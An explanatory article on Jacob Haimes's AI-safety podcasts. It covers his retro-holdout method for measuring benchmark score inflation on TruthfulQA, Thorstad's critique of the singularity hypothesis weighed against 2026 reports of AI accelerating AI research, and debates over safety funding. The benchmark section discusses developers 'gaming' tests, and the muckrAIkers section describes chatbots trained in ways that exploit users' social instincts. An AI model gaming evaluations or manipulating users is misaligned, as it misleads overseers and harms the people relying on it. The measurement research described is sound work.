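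*BlueDot Stories* is the most similar show, because it is about how people came to work on AI safety. BlueDot Impact started it in 2025, and one early guest had received 700 job rejections. Kidd appeared on it on 6 January 2026, less than a month before his interview with Haimes came out, so the two interviews can be compared directly.

*Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, an hour-long episode of BlueDot Stories, follows Kidd from Brisbane to Berkeley, through depression, long COVID and a PhD he almost didn't finish. Haimes covers Kidd's career in a few minutes and spends most of his episode on how MATS works and whether its choices are fair. A discouraged newcomer would probably get more from the BlueDot episode, and someone preparing an application would get more from Haimes. BlueDot also recruits people into the field, so it has less reason than Haimes to ask what happens to those the field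 doesn't support.

Ang's two interviews differ in a similar way. Most chapters of the Future of Life Institute podcast interview are about the dangers of AI and how to influence AI companies. Haimes covers the dangers too, but he also asks about elitism and about people who don't fit the usual profile. Many podcasts feature experts on AI risk, but fewer hosts question the field's recruiters about the people they leave out.

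### Who is listening

The public evidence suggests a small audience. In June 2026, the show had five ratings on Apple Podcasts, all five stars. On Castbox, a smaller podcast app, it had four subscribers and 22 plays across 28 episodes in March 2026. These are weak measures, since most listeners never rate a podcast and neither figure includes people who use other apps. The five ratings could also have come from friends, and they don't show whether anyone changed careers.

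Forum comments are more informative about individuals, but there are few of them. The reader who thanked Haimes in 2023 did so for a written reply rather than an episode.

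## Haimes's sceptical views and the arguments over them

Haimes doubts much of what people at AI companies and safety organisations claim about AI. He has expressed these doubts in research papers, in his questions to guests and, most bluntly, on *muckrAIkers*, the show he hosts with Igor Krawczuk. His research deals with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that companies use to score and compare their models.

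### Testing whether scores are inflated

Once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in the text used to train new models. A model may then score well because it has already seen the questions in training. Researchers could check for this if the benchmark's makers had kept some questions private, but most publish everything. In *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), Haimes, Wenner and colleagues worked out how to create the missing private questions afterwards, as a set they call a retro-holdout. The idea goes back to the hackathon Haimes's team won in 2023.

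Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. Researchers write 200 new ones modelled on randomly chosen old ones, then check that nobody can tell the two sets apart. To check that the new questions are no harder, they test a model trained before the benchmark came out. It gets 82 of the old questions right and 80 of the new ones, so the difficulty looks about the same. A recent model then gets 160 of the old questions right (80%) but only 136 of the new ones (68%). The difference of 12 percentage points is the inflation. With sets of this size, luck would rarely produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce one of three points.

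Haimes and his colleagues applied the method to TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They matched only part of its "Misconceptions" category. The original team had picked out especially hard questions using a version of GPT-3 that is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. Haimes's team wrote every new question without help from language models, which was slow but kept model-generated patterns out of the set.

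The new set passed four tests. Three older models' scores differed by no more than 3.3 points between the two sets. A small language model trained to sort the questions into old and new was right 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The last test found no significant difference between the sets in how close in meaning their questions were to each other.

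The team then scored 20 models on both sets and found scores inflated by up to 16 points. GPT-3.5's score was inflated by 13.1 points, GPT-4's by 11.1 and Mistral 7B's by 8.5.

Passing the tests means only that the team found no difference between the sets. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on difficulty was more than seven points, so the new questions may be a little harder. That could explain some of the smaller gaps, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points.

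Haimes and colleagues go too far in concluding that developers will game tests unless someone oversees them. Their definition of gaming covers any process that opens a gap between scores and real usefulness, so it includes a company accidentally collecting test answers when it scrapes the web. Their results show that scores were inflated, but not that anyone meant to inflate them.

The method has been hard to extend. The 2024 paper covers only one benchmark, and its new question set can't be used on the leading models of 2026 because it is only reliable for models whose training data ends before January 2024, when parts of the set went online. Another team had written a new version of a school arithmetic benchmark and found accuracy drops of up to 13%. Haimes and his colleagues ran their own tests on that version and could distinguish it from the original, so part of the drop may come from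 differences between the questions. For future benchmarks, they suggest the simpler remedy of keeping some questions private from the start and retiring the benchmark when scores on the private and public questions diverge.

In 2025 Haimes co-wrote HumanAgencyBench, which tests whether AI assistants leave people in control of their own decisions, for instance by asking clarifying questions. This time the team used language models to write the test questions and grade the answers, which makes a large benchmark affordable but gives up the protection against bias that he had insisted on a year earlier. That December he returned to the ways benchmarks fail in a podcast interview with Sean McGregor.

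### Thorstad's case against the singularity

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, came on the show in November 2025 to criticise one of the best-known arguments for fearing AI. In the episode, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Haimes explains the argument with an example. An AI system designs a better version of itself in two months, and the new version designs a better one in a single month. If every step took half as long as the one before, an infinite number of versions would fit into four months.

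The singularity hypothesis is that some quantity, usually intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate once AI can improve itself, and that this growth will continue until it causes a break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad accepts the first part for the sake of argument. Haimes finds the idea of intelligence problematic, but Thorstad told him that this objection doesn't remove the worry. If machines far outperformed people on a hundred different tests of reasoning, saying that the tests don't measure intelligence would be little comfort. Haimes found this helpful and dropped the objection.

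Thorstad's quarrel is with the growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that it would be fast enough for long enough:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
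- A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Performance grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly steady gains.

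He also answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort rises in step with intelligence, *I*, and the difficulty stays constant, the rate is proportional to *I* and growth is exponential. Bostrom assumed instead the difficulty falls as 1/*I*. The rate is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, which is 18 months in his example.

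Bostrom defended the claim that difficulty falls by pointing to the steady doubling of computer power, which he attributed to roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the doubling continued only because companies spent vastly more on that research. This is a good answer to Bostrom's historical argument, but it doesn't settle what happens when AI systems supply the effort themselves.

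Some people tell Thorstad that they can worry about human extinction without believing in a singularity. He replies that many of them still have to believe in one. They put the risk of extinction this century at 10 or 20%, and they think protecting the distant future matters more than anything else. But if the risk stayed that high, humanity would last only five to ten more centuries on average, leaving little distant future to protect. They therefore have to believe that the danger will soon drop sharply, usually because they expect a vastly superior AI to remove it. His reply doesn't reassure people who worry about extinction simply because they don't want to die this century.

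### What the evidence of November 2026 changes

A year after the interview, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the work, studying internal performance data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

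Inflated scores are unlikely to explain this, because the inflation would have to grow quickly to create a false acceleration. If every model's score were 10 points too high, the differences between models would be unchanged.

The finding bears directly on the second part of the hypothesis, because a doubling in the pace of improvement is accelerating growth. It also weakens two of Thorstad's objections in the short term, since neither a scarcity of good ideas nor any bottleneck has yet slowed Anthropic down. He had allowed for some of this in his paper, writing that scarcer ideas may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond existing knowledge.

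His other objections are largely intact. One year of faster progress can't show that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, and METR's evidence doesn't bear on the physical limits or the final break in history. Thorstad made a similar complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who had supported the hypothesis with a single example, Alan Turing's success in designing computers. Thorstad called this a local observation from a time when easy discoveries were plentiful. METR's observation is also local, but it comes after decades of research, when progress should be slowing if Thorstad's argument is right.

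In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Thorstad disputes that it will compound.

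The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Thorstad told Haimes he was disheartened that the group had presented thin research as a story that would spread online. Haimes found the story compelling but suspected that the research behind it was shoddy. Its measurable predictions for 2025 were somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to 75%. Lifland and colleagues estimated that by November 2026 the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Thorstad may still be right about how the group presented its work, but the group forecast the direction and rough speed of events better than he or Haimes gave it credit for.

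The evidence also favours a weaker version of the hypothesis. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author argue in *rebooting the singularity* that rapid progress short of the full singularity would be nearly as worrying for safety, and that predicting it is much easier to defend. Thorstad complained to Haimes that people add the word "weak" to back out of their earlier claims, and Haimes agreed, because the strong version had already influenced policy and funding. The complaint is fair about how the argument has changed, but someone deciding what to do about AI today needs to know whether the weak version is true, and METR's findings make that more likely. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but considers dangerous leaps in ability over a short period credible.

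A reader of Davidson's paper objected that two copies of an AI system are not like two researchers, because the second copy brings no new ideas or training. METR's findings don't resolve this objection. The co-author replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and work on separate problems, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader granted that a few copies would help, but answered that a company staffed entirely by copies would share all the engineer's blind spots, so each further copy would add less. If the reader is right, AI research could accelerate for a while and then stall even with plenty of computing power.

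### Whether AI safety takes money from the poor

Thorstad's practical complaint to Haimes was that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each donation, has moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from saving lives at $5,000 each. He said much of that money has gone to expensive salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. He also thinks that funders have narrowed the term "AI safety" to mean preventing extinction, and that people working on other dangers, such as military AI, struggle to get money.

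Haimes agreed about the term but objected that the money is tiny compared with what technology companies spend. He then checked the figures and added an aside to the episode, estimating that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, including $136 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gave about $280 million to global health and wellbeing. Private investment in AI that year was $150 billion, more than 800 times the total for safety.

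These figures make "billions" look too high, at least for AI safety alone. Thorstad answered that comparisons with company spending are beside the point, because effective altruists claim to care about what each extra dollar achieves. He is right about that. At $5,000 a life, $180 million could save 36,000 people, if health charities could use it all at that price. Whether the money is misspent therefore depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much safety work reduces the risk. METR's findings strengthen the case that powerful AI could come soon, but they don't show that the grants make it safer.

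Thorstad also advised asking whether a donation moves money towards poor countries or towards California. He said that cash transfers and malaria nets reduce the concentration of wealth and power, while paying a research lab in California probably increases it. Haimes shares the worry about concentrated power, but the test is too simple. Thorstad writes that if the singularity hypothesis is true, sharing out the AI companies' enormous profits becomes one of the most important policy issues. Paying someone in California to work on rules for sharing those profits might then do more for poor countries than spending the same money on nets.

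### Haimes on the AI safety community and the companies

Haimes is sometimes harsher than his guests. Thorstad has taken several grants from effective altruists and praised them for listening to people who think they are wrong. Haimes, who acknowledged that he is also partly paid with such money, answered that the community is an echo chamber that defends established arguments because they are established. Thorstad replied that groupthink is a general human problem. The grants are some evidence that effective altruists listen to their critics, though it is possible to fund critics without considering their arguments.

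Thorstad and Haimes both want more rigorous publications. Thorstad complains that people send him forum posts and chat logs to refute, and Haimes criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for releasing "papers" that no outsider has checked. METR's work partly meets Haimes's demand, because outsiders examined Anthropic's own data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

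Journals are too slow to be the only remedy. Thorstad had wanted to write his reply since about 2021, but *Philosophical Studies* did not accept it until March 2024. Anyone who waits that long for confirmation that AI research is accelerating will get it too late to act on it.

Haimes takes another of his criticisms from Krawczuk, who introduced him to Pascal's mugging in their 2024 interview. In this thought experiment, a stranger promises an enormous reward, or threatens enormous suffering, and the stakes are so high that it seems rational to obey even if he is almost certainly lying. Haimes thinks that talk of AI bringing either paradise or doom works on people in the same way. Thorstad was more cautious, saying that it is very hard to find a theory of rational choice that ignores tiny chances of huge gains without causing other problems.

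The comparison fits some arguments about the very distant future but not most fears about AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 or 20% this century isn't acting on a tiny probability, and people buy insurance against much less likely events. Their estimate may be wrong, but then the dispute is about evidence. The comparison works better against individual donors, whose gifts are very unlikely to decide the outcome.

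On *muckrAIkers*, Haimes and Krawczuk attack AI safety as companies practise it. Krawczuk opens the autumn 2025 episode *AI Safety for Who?* by promising to explain why AI safety makes listeners "actively less safe". He and Haimes argue that the training that makes chatbots "safe" also makes them seem human, and so exploits people's social instincts. Part of this training steers a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly. The pair also say that large companies promote chatbots for "wellness" while avoiding the liability that comes with providing healthcare.

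The harm to users is a serious concern, and Haimes later interviewed two people from the Human Line Project about it. But the hosts put too much of the blame on safety. Models learn from text that people wrote, so without this training they would still sound human, and they would be more likely to give dangerous advice. Companies also use the same methods to make chatbots pleasant, which is good for business. The hosts propose borrowing from the rules for self-driving cars, which is compatible with most safety research, and a regulator would need good tests to enforce such rules.

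The hosts have also spent much time on hype. In one episode, they challenge what muckrAIkers calls "wild claims" about AI's economic impact, including that it will automate expensive work such as programming. In the Thorstad interview, recorded two months after the release of GPT-5, Haimes asked whether people would keep exposing the story of constant improvement as a façade, and whether the AI bubble would burst. Thorstad declined to make predictions, warning that sceptics keep embarrassing themselves by saying AI will never do something that it then does six months later.

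His caution has held up better than Haimes's suspicion. AI companies may still be overvalued, but progress didn't stall. Two weeks after the report on Anthropic, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title from tests of publicly available models, and added that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Haimes was right that measurement is a problem, but it is now also hard to make tests that keep up with the models.

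In March 2026, Haimes and Krawczuk devoted an episode to "the mythical AI bear", which Audible describes as a straw-man version of the AI critic. They worked through a viral blog post that they considered typical of the genre. They have a point, since many critics object to who controls AI and whom it harms, whether or not the technology works. But some critics do expect AI to stop improving. Thorstad had described such people to Haimes five months earlier, and Haimes's own question about the façade came close to their view.
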